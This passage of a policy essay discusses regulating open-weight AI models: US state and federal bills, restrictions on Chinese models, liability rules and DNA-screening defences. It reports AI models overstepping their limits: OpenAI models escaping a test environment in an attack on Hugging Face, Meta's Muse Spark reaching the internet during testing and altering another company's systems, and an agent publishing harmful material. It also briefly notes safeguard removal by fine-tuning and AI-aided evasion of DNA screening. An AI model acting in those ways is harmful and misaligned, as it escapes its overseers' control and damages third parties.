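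Three states have since passed laws that mainly require disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. Under the law, deploying a model includes making it available for others to modify or copy, so publishing weights counts as deployment.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same date and requires large developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

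These laws apply to developers mainly based on their size, so a large company cannot avoid its duties by publishing the weights. But a company below New York's revenue threshold could release a very capable open model without having those duties. Incident reports are less useful for open models because a developer can report only the incidents it hears of. An audit can take place before release, but it limits harm only if the developer acts on the results.

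Three federal proposals would go further. None had become law by 4 December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Blocking an open model would be much more useful before the developer uploads the weights than afterwards.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act fits open models best in this respect, because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so it would depend more on whether the regulator was willing to block a particular release in time.

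The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could examine a model while its weights are still private. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That wording fits the July attack on Hugging Face, since OpenAI had not meant its models to leave the test environment, but it fits misuse poorly because the model then does what its user intends. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, several times as long as open models would need, at their recent pace, to catch up with today's best closed ones.

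### The dispute over Chinese models

The measures US officials discussed in July 2026 were based on a model's origin rather than its test results. Officials considered barring American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Axios reports that they also weighed sanctions against Chinese developers accused of stealing American research through distillation, which means training a model on the output of a more advanced one.

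In a statement Anthropic published that month, Amodei argued that barring American businesses from using these models would do nothing to prevent cyberattacks or biological attacks, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". Criminals would keep downloading the models. He acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but denied that this was his aim.

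Amodei's main fear, ahead of the misuse of open models, is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful models and use them for war or repression. Such a government could train a model in secret and give it only to its army and security services, so a rule about open weights would make no difference. Besides mandatory testing, he wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China and to stop large-scale distillation, which lets developers build better models than their chips would otherwise allow. These two restrictions apply before a model exists, so they avoid the problem of recalling copies. They would also slow Chinese developers whose open models are harmless and useful.

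The case for restricting some open models can rest on safety, whatever their country of origin. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, wants to outlaw any model, open or closed, that fails a safety assessment, but he rejects a general ban on open models. He reported in August that the Trump administration's new voluntary review of AI models apparently left out open-weight ones.

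In MacCarthy's best example, from the United States, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet during cybersecurity testing because a testing company had set up the test wrongly. The model then altered another company's internal systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of a newer version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy sees no reason why publishing the weights should excuse Meta from testing the new version just as thoroughly.

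Critics reply that safety testing an open model is pointless, because anyone can remove the safeguards afterwards. MacCarthy answers that people can also remove the safeguards from closed models, for instance by fine-tuning them through the developer's service. They can, but the developer of a closed model can still revoke their access. A better answer is to test what the model can do after retraining, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

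A ban is harder to enforce. The AI reporter Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, argues that people around the world share published weights within minutes, so a US ban would stop only law-abiding companies and researchers. MacCarthy responds that people need a site such as Hugging Face to get the weights, or a cloud company to run them, and that US law can reach both. Governments also ban guns and child abuse images without expecting everyone to obey.

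MacCarthy's argument is strongest for very large models, which few people can run at home, and weaker for small models and any that people already share over BitTorrent, as they did with LLaMA. He accepts that foreign hosts and data centres are a real gap, and proposes to close it through cooperation with China. The US and China were due to begin talks on AI safety in September. He thinks the US would have more influence in those talks if it required every model sold in America to meet its safety rules.

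Chinese developers kept releasing new models after the July discussion, including GLM-5.3 in August and Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. China's 2023 rules for generative AI apply to both open and closed models, but Özcan and colleagues found that the rules focus mainly on content control, intellectual property and users' rights, and less on testing models for unexpected behaviour.

### Who should answer for harm

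In *Responsibility follows control*, Dries Buytaert, the founder of the open-source website software Drupal, argues that each party should be responsible for the decisions it controls. A developer controls training, testing and the decision to release. A host controls how it checks files and what it tells people about their origin. A company that builds a product around a model decides which data and tools the model can use and which actions need a person's approval. Buytaert holds users responsible for deliberate misuse.

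Buytaert compares this with the rules for driving. Governments set safety standards for carmakers and require drivers to pass a test, and many American states can hold a bar liable if it serves a visibly drunk person who later causes harm. Several parties share the responsibility because each could have prevented the accident.

He would let a government block a release only if it had clear evidence that releasing the model would make catastrophic harm much easier than closed models and other tools already do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger instead of moving it to another country or website. In July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that any open model had become that dangerous, though he expected one to do so eventually.

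Buytaert's rule works well when the responsible person can be found. It would place most of the blame for what the agent MJ Rathbun published on its operator, who wrote its instructions and let it publish without review. But the operator was anonymous, so Shambaugh would have struggled to sue. With open models, the person with the most control over a model's final use is often the hardest to trace. Victims may then turn to the developer, who can be located and has money.

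Full liability for developers would give them a strong reason to test, but it could also prevent useful releases. Suppose an open model would bring its users $100 million in benefits and cause $10 million in harm, while its developer would earn $2 million. If the developer had to pay for all the harm, it would lose $8 million by publishing, so it would keep the model closed and the public would lose $90 million in net benefits. If the developer had to pay nothing, it would publish even if the harm were $200 million. A compromise is to make the developer pay only if it skipped reasonable precautions, such as a worst-case test. Courts would then have to decide which precautions were reasonable, and there is still no common standard for testing open models.

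The EU has adopted a division of this kind for ordinary defects. Its 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Victims must prove that a defect caused the damage, but they don't have to prove negligence. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a product is liable for damage from the product's defects. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control becomes liable as its maker. These rules suit flaws better than misuse, since a model that does what a criminal asks may have no defect in the legal sense.

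### Defences outside the model

Some defences work whichever model an attacker has. A browser with the latest security fixes resists attacks on the flaws they address, whether the attacker used GLM-5.3, a closed model or no AI. Someone who wants to build a dangerous virus from a model's instructions would usually have to buy synthetic DNA. The company that makes it can compare the order with the genetic sequences of known threats and check who the customer is, and fine-tuning the model doesn't remove these checks.

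In practice, the screening has had serious gaps, because many companies either did not screen properly or were easy to fool. In 2024 Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that they had used simple disguises to order pieces of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and that 36 supplied them. The experiment tested only whether someone could obtain the pieces, and turning them into a working virus takes considerable skill.

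AI can also help people evade the screening. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and colleagues used open-source AI software to redesign 72 harmful proteins so that their genetic sequences looked different. The screening programs that DNA companies use did not reliably recognise the new versions. The researchers and the programs' makers then worked on an update, after which the programs caught, on average, about 97% of the versions most likely to still work. The team did not make the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been harmful.

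The update protects against people who use any version of the design software, even copies that are never updated, but only where a DNA company installs it. An attacker needs just one supplier that doesn't screen orders, and some laboratories have machines that make short pieces of DNA. Lawmakers could require every supplier and every maker of such machines to screen orders. That would be far easier to enforce than a rule for everyone who has downloaded a model, but other countries would still need to adopt similar laws.
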